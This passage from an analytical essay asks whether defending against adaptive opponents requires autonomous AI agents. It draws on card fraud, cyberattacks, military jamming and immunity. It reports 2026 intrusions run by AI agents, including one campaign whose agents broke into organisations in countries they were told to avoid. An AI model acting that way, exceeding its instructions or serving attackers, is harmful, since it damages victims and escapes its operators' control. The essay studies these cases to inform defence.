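| 7 days | 350 | 175 |
| 8 days | 400 | 213 |

The detector has enough examples after eight days. If training and testing take one more day, fraudsters will have used the trick on 450 cards by the time the new version is ready. Instant training and testing would spare 50 of those cards, while instant labels would spare 200. A bank that already retrains every night would gain very little by retraining every hour.

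An autonomous agent would have to wait for the same disputes unless it found out about the fraud sooner, for instance by messaging the cardholder after a doubtful payment. Banks already send such messages as part of a bounded service. More than 90% of the accounts in the same study had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and a detector can use those payments to reconsider the first one before any dispute arrives. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) notes that some systems also look for unusual clusters of payments, which requires no labels.

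Declined payments cause a different problem, because a payment that never went through can't lead to a dispute. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats the labels for these payments as missing because of the model's own decisions. If a detector wrongly declines every payment to a certain kind of shop, retraining on disputes will never correct it. One remedy is to approve a random sample of the payments the detector flags. The invented detector above raises 1,138 alarms per million payments. If the bank let 1% of those payments through at random, it would approve about eleven, of which one or two would be fraudulent. At the 2024 average of €76 per fraudulent card payment, the bank would get an unbiased estimate of the false-alarm rate for only about €105.

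Evaluating a new fraud detection model takes longer than training it. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more to evaluate one, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), and first run it alongside the old model without using its output to make decisions. In the meantime, software can estimate a model's accuracy from the probabilities it gives, but these estimates usually become too optimistic when the pattern of fraud changes, as it can when fraudsters find a new method.

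### Chips, passcodes and persuasion

Fraud accounted for about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024, and 0.033% of the value of card payments, or 3.3 cents in every €100. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, provides a longer series for Britain in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
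| Total losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Cases | 1.82m | 3.78m |
| Losses from counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Losses from remote purchases | £432.3m | £423.5m |

The loss per pound fell by about a third while the number of cases doubled, so criminals now steal smaller amounts from more people.

Counterfeit card fraud began to fall in 2008. Criminals make fake cards by copying the magnetic stripe of a real one, which doesn't work in shops that read the chip instead. UK Finance credits chips for the decline and notes that criminals now typically use counterfeits in countries that haven't adopted them. Remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online or by phone, makes up 71% of card losses. The growth of online shopping would have brought some of that fraud anyway, so chips didn't necessarily displace all of it.

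Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, with the aim of reducing remote fraud. The customer has to confirm a payment in a second way, for example with a code sent to a phone, and for remote payments the code works only for that amount and that payee. The card fraud rate was about seventeen times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law doesn't apply, than for domestic payments, though foreign payments may also be riskier for other reasons. Among credit transfers, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks ask for authentication when a payment is large or looks risky.

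Some fraudsters have responded to payment authentication by targeting payments that are exempt from it. Others trick customers into revealing their one-time codes and use these to add the stolen card to a digital wallet. Even so, the codes seem to have limited losses, since the average loss from a fraudulent remote purchase in Britain fell from £300 to £132 in a decade.

Fraudsters can also persuade customers to send the money themselves. In the EEA, such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of all fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, according to the EBA (2025). British banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Losses from it rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. The shift continued in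 the first half of 2026, when authorised fraud rose by 22% and unauthorised fraud fell by 2%, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

Even within authorised fraud, one method grew after banks introduced a defence against another. Banks now check whether a payee's name matches the account, which helps when a criminal impersonates the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details. Scams that redirect a payment in this way fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. But the check can't help when the payee is who the customer thinks, and the investment or romance is false. Losses from investment and romance scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Part of the rise reflects old crimes, since victims can take years to realise what has happened, which makes the label delay far longer than the ten days typical of stolen cards.

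A model that scores payments is poorly placed to catch authorised fraud, because the real customer makes the payment, wants it to go through and will probably ignore a warning. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average, and the early ones tend to be small. Banks often can't see the evidence of fraud, since two-thirds of authorised fraud cases in a UK Finance sample began online. In one trial, sharing the industry's intelligence with a large online platform raised the platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. UK Finance has a reason to stress the role of technology companies, because it wants them to pay more of the cost of fraud. Even so, banks clearly need information from outside the payment system to detect this fraud.

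### Changing the opponent's options

Chip cards, one-time codes and authenticated email all limit what an opponent can do, whatever model scores the payment or message. They have probably done as much against the attacks they target as any improvement in the classifiers. They also take a long time to introduce. The EU passed its law on strong authentication in 2015, adopted the technical standards in 2018 and introduced the requirement in 2020. No defender could have made such changes alone, since a chip, for example, is useless until shops have machines that can read it. An autonomous agent working for one bank would have had the same problem.

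Governments can also change who bears the losses from fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives the banks a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments. Losses have still risen, though they might have risen faster without the rule.

Card fraud detection is fairly good evidence that a service can last against adaptive opponents if it is kept updated. Its objective, to stop fraud without turning away honest customers, has hardly changed in decades, while banks have moved from hand-written rules to neural networks and added methods that trace links between accounts. Spam filters have a similar history. In both fields, programs adjusted the models' weights, but people decided when a filter had to read images or a bank had to ask for a second proof of identity.

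However, stable losses don't prove that detectors are keeping up. A bank could prevent nearly all card fraud by declining every slightly unusual payment, but it would lose its customers, so it accepts some fraud. If fraud became harder to detect, the bank could keep its losses steady by declining more legitimate payments. UK Finance says banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but this is the industry's own figure, and blocked payments leave no charge for customers to dispute, so disputes can't confirm that they were fraudulent.

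The total value of payment fraud in the EEA rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, mostly because of credit transfers. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports a further rise in Ireland. WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the value of fraud in Belgium grew by 35% in 2025, with credit transfers making up more than 83% of it.

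The history of spam filtering is also skewed towards the filters that worked. Gmail's success is easy to find, but an organisation that stopped running its own mail server because it couldn't keep spam out leaves no record of how much it blocked.

People also did much of the defending. In April 2025, a worker at a British bank branch called the police about two customers who had paid roofers £16,000 and come back for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. Calls like this prevented £58.8 million of losses that year, and a specialist, industry-funded police unit prevented another £273 million. CAIS allows for human agents like these, but because they contributed so much, the record is weak evidence of how the same services would do with fewer people.

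Neither record includes an autonomous agent for comparison. An agent with access only to the payment data would probably classify a romance scam victim's transfer as ordinary, as the bank's detector does.

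## How fast attackers move and how fast defenders respond

A romance scam unfolds over weeks, so a bank has some time to learn about it. An intruder in a computer network may need only minutes to do serious damage, and more intruders now use AI agents to work faster. This speed strengthens the objection from adaptive opponents, because if an attacker completes several attempts while an update awaits approval, the defence is always fitted to an earlier attack.

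### When every update arrives late

If an attacker switches to a new method every *s* hours and the defender needs *d* hours to notice the change and install an approved update, the defence is out of date for a fraction *d/s* of the time. If *d* is larger than *s*, the defence is always out of date.

| | Attacker switches every | An update takes | Defence is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | 30 days | 6 days | 20% of the time |
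| Automated attacker, human defenders | 1 hour | 6 days | Always, by about 144 methods |
| Automation on both sides | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 20% of the time |
| Automation on both sides, with a day for human approval | 1 hour | 24 hours 12 minutes | Always, by about 24 methods |

Only the ratio of the attackers' speed to the defenders' speed matters, so neither side gains if both become a hundred times faster. In the last row, which is the objector's best case, automating everything except the approval cuts the delay from six days to one, but the defence is still never up to date.

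Real attackers don't switch methods on a regular timetable. If they switch at random moments, *s* hours apart on average, the defence is up to date only when the current method has already lasted longer than the response time *d*. The probability of that is *e*^(−*d/s*), so the defence is out of date 1 − *e*^(−*d/s*) of the time. When *d* equals *s*, this is 63%, compared with 100% if attackers switched at regular intervals. If approval takes a day and attackers switch hourly, the defence is almost always out of date in both cases.

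Both formulas assume that each update stops only one method, but some defences stop many. For example, disconnecting a computer from the network blocks everything an attacker could do over that connection. If a defence takes six days to install and attackers need 60 days to find a way around it, the defence is out of date 10% of the time, however many methods attackers try each hour. A defender can therefore gain by lengthening *s* as well as shortening *d*.

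### From a published fix to an attack

Software makers publish updates to fix security flaws, but attackers can learn from each update that older versions have a weakness. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an AI system that takes advantage of this. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers found the system on a server its operator had left open to the internet. It read new fixes for popular website software, worked out what they repaired, and attacked sites that hadn't installed them. Nobody had to approve each attack, and Google said it had not seen attackers do this before without human involvement.

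The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had evidently broken in somewhere. But Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that Google did not show that every attack the system built had worked, or that every stage of each intrusion was autonomous. Google also sells a remedy, automated patching, which it promotes in its own short announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

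GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, published a detailed timeline of a campaign against PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing. PaperCut announced the flaws on 27 August 2026. An attacker set up an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and broke into a real victim's server at 18:39, just under four hours later. In between, the attacker's AI agents built a tool and revised it twice within eleven minutes. Once the full campaign began the next morning, they compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually counted at least 440 compromised installations and traced them to 395 organisations in 48 countries. Blackpoint Cyber, another security company, recovered files from the campaign, and its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* gives the same starting date and a similar pace.

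The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. This was partly because of good defences, including a web firewall that stopped at least one attempt, and partly because the attacker had not followed up on many of the victims when GreyNoise last looked. The attacker had already collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 installations, so the damage may have grown later.

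Even this attacker was sometimes slow. The agents stopped on the first afternoon to ask for permission to continue, and GreyNoise's timeline lists no events between 21:00 that evening and 07:00 the next day. The longest delay was the four days between PaperCut's announcement and the attacker's first move, so an organisation that installed the fix within three days would have escaped the attack.

In June 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gave federal bodies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. That may be too long. Veracode, which sells software security tools, reports a case in which attackers began trying to exploit a flaw three days after the fix came out. Hindustan Times reports that security researchers used AI to build working attacks on the PaperCut flaws within a day. India's cybersecurity agency has asked organisations to take no more than 12 hours, "where feasible",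 to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting on internet-facing systems.

Most organisations take far longer to patch. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report found that the median time for full patching rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and that about 31% of breaches began with a flaw the victim hadn't patched. The 43-day median covers flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use. It probably understates the problem, because Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws. With fewer than half fixed, a median across all of them can't be calculated yet, so the 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fully patched.

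The data came largely from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Qualys describes its contribution as more than a billion anonymised records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The records suggest that workload explains much of the delay. According to Security Point Break (2026), vulnerable installations rose 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million, while the number that organisations fixed proactively rose about 30%, to 63.7 million. The share fixed proactively therefore fell from about 17% to about 12%.

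An organisation that took 43 days to fix PaperCut would have been exposed to this attacker for about 39 days. If the attacker had needed four minutes to prepare instead of four hours, the exposure would have been only about four hours longer. The defenders' slowness therefore mattered much more than the attacker's speed. PaperCut had already announced the flaws, so the attack didn't depend on outwitting anyone's defences. An update loop that promptly installs known fixes would have been enough, and it doesn't need goals of its own.

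### Once the attacker is inside

CrowdStrike, a security company, measures how long intruders take after a break-in to get from the first device they control to another. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* that this "breakout time" averaged 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018 and 29 minutes in CrowdStrike's recent data, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Defenders have long used a rule of thumb that they should detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remove them within sixty. This was fast enough when breakout took about two hours, but it is too slow when breakout takes 29 minutes. The average covers attacks in general, so AI may explain only part of the drop.

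CrowdStrike also found four groups that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in attacks between May and August 2026. One campaign compromised at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina. At one point, a defence blocked the agent's first attempt, and the agent changed tactics 29 seconds later. This is closer to the tempo argument than the PaperCut campaign, because the agent was responding to a defence. If an attacker switched tactics every 29 seconds, a defender would have to complete each update in about six seconds to be out of date only 20% of the time. No human approval process could work that fast, and neither could most automated ones if they tested the update first.

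Other security companies describe a similar change in pace. Palo Alto Networks investigated an intrusion in which, by its own estimate, AI agents did about two weeks of human work in under ten hours, though eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) notes that the methods were not especially new. The company's research team, Unit 42, also studied a campaign in which AI chose targets and started attacks by itself, but people carried out the break-ins that had confirmed effects. All these companies sell protection against fast attacks and choose which cases to publish, so their fastest cases are poor evidence of what a typical organisation faces.

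Speed also makes attackers careless. Hindustan Times reports that attackers' AI tools generate traffic that investigators can spot, and that the models sometimes invent details or even targets. GreyNoise's attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but the agents still broke into organisations in several of them, including Brazil, South Africa and China. An attacker may be able to tolerate agents that ignore instructions, but a hospital could not accept this from an agent that defends its network. However, Google expects attackers' tools to become quieter and therefore harder to detect.

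The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer organisation that warns people about flaws in their systems, took far longer to respond to an attack than to detect it. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke in through its helpdesk software using two flaws that the software's maker didn't know about. AI agents then took over. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack. If those periods followed one another, detection took about 1% of the total 28 hours 19 minutes.

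These timings come from a second-hand report. The website of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, dates the case from 22 September, which is consistent with the report, but its list of cases gives no response times. In Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), DIVD's staff call the attack "loud and very very messy" and say the agent chose each next step by itself. The attackers gained complete control of the helpdesk server in seconds and copied data. They got no further because the network was segmented, so access to one part didn't open the rest, and because of the staff's work after the attack was detected.

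An autonomous defender could have acted much sooner if it had been allowed to disconnect the helpdesk server, but so could a simple program with permission to disconnect that one server when an alarm went off. Neither could have undone what the attackers did in the first few seconds, whereas the segmentation was already in place by then.

### What bounded services can do quickly

Defenders have also automated repairs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of those, and submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

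Drexler's model assigns this kind of bounded work to services. The competition did not include an attacker who studied the repairs and responded, so it measured how fast such services work but not how they would do against one that did.

PaperCut's customers already had a repair and needed to install it, so writing one in 45 minutes would have made little difference to them. It could have made a real difference to DIVD, whose helpdesk software still had two unfixed flaws on 1 October, ten days after the attack, though one of them did not affect the newest major version. Faster repairs can help attackers if customers don't install them any sooner, because each published repair is new material for a system like the one Google found.

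Companies now sell services for several steps of the response. Google Cloud describes one that creates, verifies and prioritizes patches. It describes another that runs an ordinary update loop, in which it reads reports of new attacks, writes rules to detect them and tests the rules on synthetic events. Both descriptions are advertising and give no success rates.

Security software was already containing threats automatically in the run-up to the Tokyo Olympics. Darktrace, a security company, describes how its software responded at that time to an unauthorised miniature computer on a network. When the device began scanning other machines, the software blocked the suspicious connections for one hour. Four minutes later the device did something more unusual, and the software blocked all its outgoing traffic for ten minutes. Each block expired automatically, so a mistake would have disrupted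 one device's connections for an hour at most.

Another customer had set the software to ask for confirmation before acting. An infected device triggered an alert early in the morning, probably before the staff had logged on, and they isolated it a few hours later. Darktrace claims that its software would have prevented the attack entirely if it had not needed confirmation. That is a vendor's guess, but the software had already detected the problem and identified a response while it waited for staff to approve it.

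### Which steps need speed and which need judgement

A defender's response to an intrusion has five steps, and an average over all of them hides where the time goes.

| Step | What it involves | Needs speed | Needs open-ended judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing that something is wrong | Yes | Little if the attack is noisy, more if it is quiet |
| Investigation | Finding out what the intruder reached | Only enough to know what to isolate | Yes |
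| Decision | Choosing what to disconnect or restrict | Yes | Yes, unless people decide in advance |
| Containment | Carrying out that choice | Yes | Little |
| Repair | Removing the flaw and restoring the system | Less, if containment holds | Sometimes |

Investigation can be open-ended. DIVD's staff were still examining signs of compromise more than a week after the attack, and assumed the intruders had got in wherever they couldn't prove otherwise. If the affected machines are already isolated, a full investigation can safely take that long. Repair can safely wait too, and it benefits from the delay because a hurried update may break the system it is meant to protect.

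Some systems never get a fix. In October 2026, attackers reached the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French supermarkets. There is no public evidence that they used AI. Danfoss, which makes such controllers, said most of those that failed were older models that no longer receive updates. France's incident-response agency advised owners to take the controllers' remote access off the public internet. Owners could do that immediately, but contractors then needed a protected connection to monitor the equipment.

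Deciding is the difficult step, because someone has to quickly weigh the harm of an attack against the harm of a disconnection. Suppose isolating a machine for ten minutes costs *c* and would prevent damage of *L* if the alarm is real. Isolation is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds *c/L*. For an office laptop with *c* = £10 and *L* = £10,000, that threshold is 0.1%, so a program should isolate the laptop at almost any credible alarm. For a hospital's patient records, *c* might be £50,000 and *L* £100,000. The threshold is then 50%, and few people would want to leave the choice to a formula.

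The owner can estimate both potential losses ahead of time. Eurasia Review recommends that large operators settle in advance who may authorise emergency restrictions, which services must stay available and which substitutes are acceptable. A program can then isolate laptops automatically and leave decisions about the patient records to a person. People still make the judgement, but before an attack instead of during one. At DIVD, an order to isolate the helpdesk server one minute after the alarm would have cut the time to containment from over 28 hours to 20 minutes. That is shorter than the average breakout time of 29 minutes reported by CrowdStrike, but longer than the fastest case of 27 seconds.

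Pre-approval also works rather well against an attacker who keeps changing tactics. A rule that blocks one tactic is useless 29 seconds later if the attacker has another, while a rule that isolates the machine works against both. However, an attacker who learns what triggers isolation can set it off on purpose, making the defender disconnect its own machines. Limiting how many machines a program may isolate, and for how long, reduces this damage but also leaves a real intruder more connected machines and more time to use them.

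Some cases still need both speed and open-ended judgement. An intruder in a hospital network might take a route that nobody considered when writing the rules and, within seconds, approach a system that is dangerous to disconnect. A person on call can't respond in time, and a program with fixed permissions can do only what its rules allow, which may be nothing. An agent with wide discretion might do better if its judgement about the hospital were good enough and its owner were willing to trust it with patient records. The owner could also segment more of the network from the start, so that fewer routes lead to that system.

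The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of how common such cases are. PaperCut's customers had a fix to install, and DIVD could have isolated a helpdesk server without endangering anybody. But an adaptive opponent has reason to look for the harder cases, and will find more of them in places that can't safely disconnect their systems, such as power stations and intensive care units.

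## Military countermeasures and their reprogramming

An aircraft over enemy territory can't disconnect from enemy radar, so its crew relies on equipment that recognises the radar in time. A radar warning receiver detects pulses, measures features such as their frequency, length and rate, and compares them with a stored library of known radars. If it finds a match, it warns the crew, and the aircraft can respond with a jamming signal, flares or strips of metal foil that produce false echoes. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes this kind of matching as a "memory game".

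The US Air Force keeps the library and the prepared responses in a mission data file, which it can replace without rewriting the rest of the aircraft's software. Suppose the file describes a missile radar that sends 1,000 to 1,100 pulses a second. If the enemy raises the rate to 1,500, the receiver may report an unknown signal or mistake it for a different radar. A jammer that times false echoes to arrive just before the real ones will send them at the wrong moments. Programmers could widen the entry to cover 900 to 1,600 pulses a second, but then a harmless radar at 1,300 would also set off the warning.

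According to Vedula and colleagues, a new mission data file can describe only the kinds of threat and response that the aircraft's software already allows for. Programmers sometimes add workaround entries that make the software respond correctly, but these can cause problems when the software changes. Routine software updates take up to two years to reach the aircraft.

### The beams over Britain

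Before countermeasures were automated, people matched them to threats and updated them by hand. In June 1940, British intelligence discovered that German bombers were using a radio beam system called Knickebein to find their targets at night. A crew flew along one beam, heard dots or dashes if they strayed to either side, and dropped their bombs where a second beam crossed it. The British first jammed the beams with converted hospital equipment, then built transmitters that added their own dashes.

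The Germans already had a more precise system, X-Gerät, which used higher frequencies. The British were jamming it by the time of the raid on Coventry in November 1940, but the jamming had no effect. R. V. Jones, the physicist who had uncovered the first beams, later wrote that the jammers sent a tone of 1,500 cycles a second, while a filter in the German receivers let through only a tone of 2,000. The British found the mistake by examining a receiver from a crashed bomber. (The night was clear and moonlit, so the bombers might have found Coventry even if the jamming had worked.) When a third system came into heavy use that winter, the British were ready for it and used an idle BBC television transmitter to disrupt its distance measurements.

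Both sides also kept a countermeasure secret for fear that the enemy would copy it. Each had discovered that foil strips cut to half a radar's wavelength fill its screen with false echoes. The Royal Air Force had the strips ready for more than a year before it first dropped them, over Hamburg in July 1943, and lost only 12 of 791 bombers that night. The Germans soon sent up night fighters that hunted without guidance from the ground, and then fitted fighters with a radar whose wavelength was too long for the strips to affect it much. The British learned how this radar worked in July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake, and then cut longer strips.

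An update loop scored on each month's bomber losses would have released the strips at once. People held the strips back because they were considering how the enemy would use them a year later, although many bomber crews may have died because of the delay.

### From a new signal to a loaded file

The US Air Force has turned this work into a standard procedure. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a manual, describes roughly six steps:

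1. Intelligence agencies and aircraft collect foreign signals, and aircrews report equipment that didn't respond properly.
2. Software flags signals that have changed, and analysts judge whether the change is real.
3. A reprogramming centre works out how the change affects each system. With the commands concerned, it decides whether to do nothing, change tactics, write new data or software, or change the hardware.
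4. Engineers write the new data and test it in a laboratory, and sometimes in flight.
5. The centre distributes the file over a secret network, with messages that explain its effects.
6. A higher command authorises the change, the local commander decides which software to load, and technicians install it.

In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours of its validation. It saves some time by sending out mission data before testing whether the data work with the equipment that loads them. For urgent changes the goal is 72 hours, and routine changes wait for the next scheduled batch.

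Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do this work how long each step takes in practice. The best case below is an emergency update for one enemy radar or jammer.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Gather what is known about the transmitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
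| Write the mission data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Test an F-16 update | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

Vedula and colleagues conclude that even in the best case, an update for a single known threat can take weeks or months. The nine months of testing presumably applies to larger software changes. The manual's 24-hour period is consistent with this, because it starts only after somebody has noticed the signal and confirmed the change. They think aircraft need to adapt within seconds or minutes, because enemy radars can already change that fast or soon will. Software-controlled radars can already generate signals that nobody has recorded.

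Installing a finished file is comparatively quick, but getting permission can take longer. The 8th Fighter Wing's inspection target gave technicians two hours from notification to update the first aircraft. Under Luke Air Force Base's *Serene Byte/Pacer Ware Procedures* (2024), the operations group's commander must approve any reprogramming, and the messages that lead up to a routine upgrade can arrive months apart.

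Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded the wing that does most of this reprogramming, wanted to cut the whole process to three hours for the most serious threats. Some aircraft had been receiving updates every three months. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reports his account of an exercise in which a fighter unit "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that wasn't in its files. Experts in Florida sent a new file in time for the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had arrived, so it flew without the file and "lost" aircraft again, which a better algorithm wouldn't have prevented. The unit then loaded the file and lost no aircraft to that threat the following day.

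The F-35, America's newest fighter, needs far more data than older aircraft. In its report for 2017, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, expected that a fully verified set of mission data would take 12 to 15 months. Three years later, DOT&E found that the laboratory still lacked the equipment to test mission data realistically, and that the programme had cut the funding for flight tests of new data. The F-35's wider software was supposed to improve every six months, but setting that schedule evidently didn't speed up updates, because testing couldn't keep up. Versions reached the field with little testing in their final form, and users discovered serious problems. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, two recent versions each took 13 months from first test flight to release, and the next was still unreleased after more than 45 months. Many of that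 version's faults were in functions that had worked in earlier versions.

### Guided weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an opponent can make a weapon ineffective. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, and Russian jammers can block the satellite signal it needs. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reports that the shell's hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to Ukrainian reports based on nearly 3,000 shells. Ukraine's forces stopped using such weapons, according to two artillery commanders cited in The Japan Times (2024).

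Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks. He also said that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post that quotes him. Both accounts end at 6%, but Patt's gives six weeks for the decline and the other gives seven months. The 6% is uncertain because Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells later in the study and nobody saw where many of them landed, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted in May 2024.

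JDAM guided bombs are better evidence of what an update can do. Ukraine began using them in February 2023, and within weeks some were missing by as much as three-quarters of a mile. Improved guidance systems arrived in May, but the Russians stepped up their jamming and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The fix lasted about two months at most. More than 60% of the bombs still hit their targets for much of the year, so updating kept the weapon useful without permanently overcoming the jamming. Excalibur received no such fix, and the United States stopped supplying it. Ukrainian officials blamed slow bureaucracy. An American official replied that solutions had sometimes come within hours or days but gave no examples.

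If Patt's two weeks is typical and new mission data would restore a weapon completely, the simple formula for spam filters, *d*/(*a* + *d*), implies that a force that needs 90 days for each update is exposed 87% of the time, and one that needs three hours is exposed less than 1% of the time. But a shell that can't receive its satellite signal probably needs different hardware or another way to navigate. British Storm Shadow missiles have been harder to jam because they also compare the ground below with a stored map. Both armies have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The designers of these weapons removed something the opponent could attack, much as chip cards did for payments, rather than making the weapons adapt in flight.

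### Boyd's cycle and its critics

Soldiers often discuss tempo using the ideas of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using experience and training to make sense of what one has observed. Boyd argued that a side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has understood it, so the opponent's actions no longer suit the situation. One of his examples was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters beat Soviet-built MiG-15s that could outclimb them. Boyd thought this was because F-86 pilots could see more and switch between manoeuvres faster, though many of them were also better trained.

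The military historian Stephen Robinson has argued that Boyd relied on unreliable accounts of German campaigns. Jim Storr, a former British officer, objects that armies don't take Boyd's four steps in turn, because they continue to observe and decide while they act. American reprogramming centres, for example, start writing a new file before analysts have confirmed that the threat is real. Frans Osinga, who is more sympathetic to Boyd, thinks that Boyd's readers have overemphasised speed at the expense of orientation.

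The Coventry raid supports Osinga's reading. The British had observed the beams, decided to jam them and acted in time, but they had misunderstood the signal and used the wrong tone. Going through the same cycle faster would not have corrected that mistake. Speed matters more once a defender can tell what has changed, so an attacker benefits from making changes that are hard to interpret.

### What the device may change by itself

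The most direct way to shorten the cycle is to let the aircraft complete it alone. Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to recognise an unfamiliar signal, choose a response and adjust it during the engagement. A system might try one jamming technique, check whether the radar still seems to be tracking the aircraft, and try another if so. An enemy who knew this could pretend to lose the aircraft, so that the system settled on a technique that didn't work.

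Such systems were still immature when Vedula and colleagues wrote. In one experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a neural network learned to identify a signal's modulation type, a much easier task than defeating an unknown radar. The main obstacle is a lack of good data. A spam filter can be trained on millions of reports, but recordings of enemy signals are often poor and unlabelled, and Koslov expects adversaries to keep some signals unused until wartime. In 2023 he thought equipment able to reprogram itself was "pretty far away". In another Breaking Defense article, he put devices that decide and act by themselves "a few years away".

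Military rules can give a jammer considerable freedom to choose and tune responses that people have tested in advance, but much less to invent its own. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires a special senior review of many such weapons but exempts those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which includes some jamming. The directive also calls for new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon system operates, and nobody can run those during an engagement. Jammers must also avoid frequencies that commanders list as needed by their own forces.

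The table compares where each part of the work was done in 1940 with American practice in the mid-2020s.

| Part of the adaptation | 1940 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a response to a known signal | Jammer operators | Largely software on the aircraft |
| Spotting a change in an enemy signal | Analysts | Software and analysts on the ground |
| Designing a response to a new signal | Scientists | Engineers on the ground, with experiments in onboard learning |
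| Deciding whether to use a new countermeasure | Political and military leaders | Commanders |

Much of the recent automation has gone into the organisation on the ground. According to Defense Daily's *USAF Looks to Finish RF EW Demonstrator Effort in FY 2024*, the air force planned to give Koslov's wing in Florida a cognitive system for rapid reprogramming. Vedula and colleagues also recommend that the air force introduce these systems in supporting roles before putting them in fighter cockpits. The F-35's next electronic warfare upgrade depends on new onboard computers, and by September 2025 the American services had received no combat-capable aircraft with these computers.

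A jammer that tunes its signal by watching the enemy radar would pass the causal test for an agent, because it would act differently if its signals had different effects. But it would plan at most minutes ahead and could do little except transmit. The organisation behind it plans years ahead, chooses which wars to prepare for and wants to survive. The need for speed is a reason to move recognition and tuning into the aircraft, but hardly a reason to give the aircraft the organisation's broader goals.

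Commanders also have a reason to restrict what the fastest jammer can do on its own. If it uses its best technique as soon as it meets a difficult radar, it reveals that technique to the enemy, who may have a countermeasure ready for the next engagement. Commanders have to decide whether one aircraft's safety is worth that loss, as the British did with the foil strips, and the answer depends on battles about which the jammer has no information.

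## Immune systems and coevolution

The objection from adaptive opponents holds that only a goal-directed agent can keep adapting to an enemy. The immune system is probably the clearest counterexample. Antibodies are proteins that stick to viruses, bacteria and other invaders, and a person can make one that fits a microbe no human has met before. No central controller decides which antibodies the body makes, and the cells that produce them don't plan ahead or weigh one infection against another. Species also adapt to their parasites without anyone directing them, but hosts sometimes lose these contests, and even the species that survive suffer a great many deaths.

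### How the body finds an antibody

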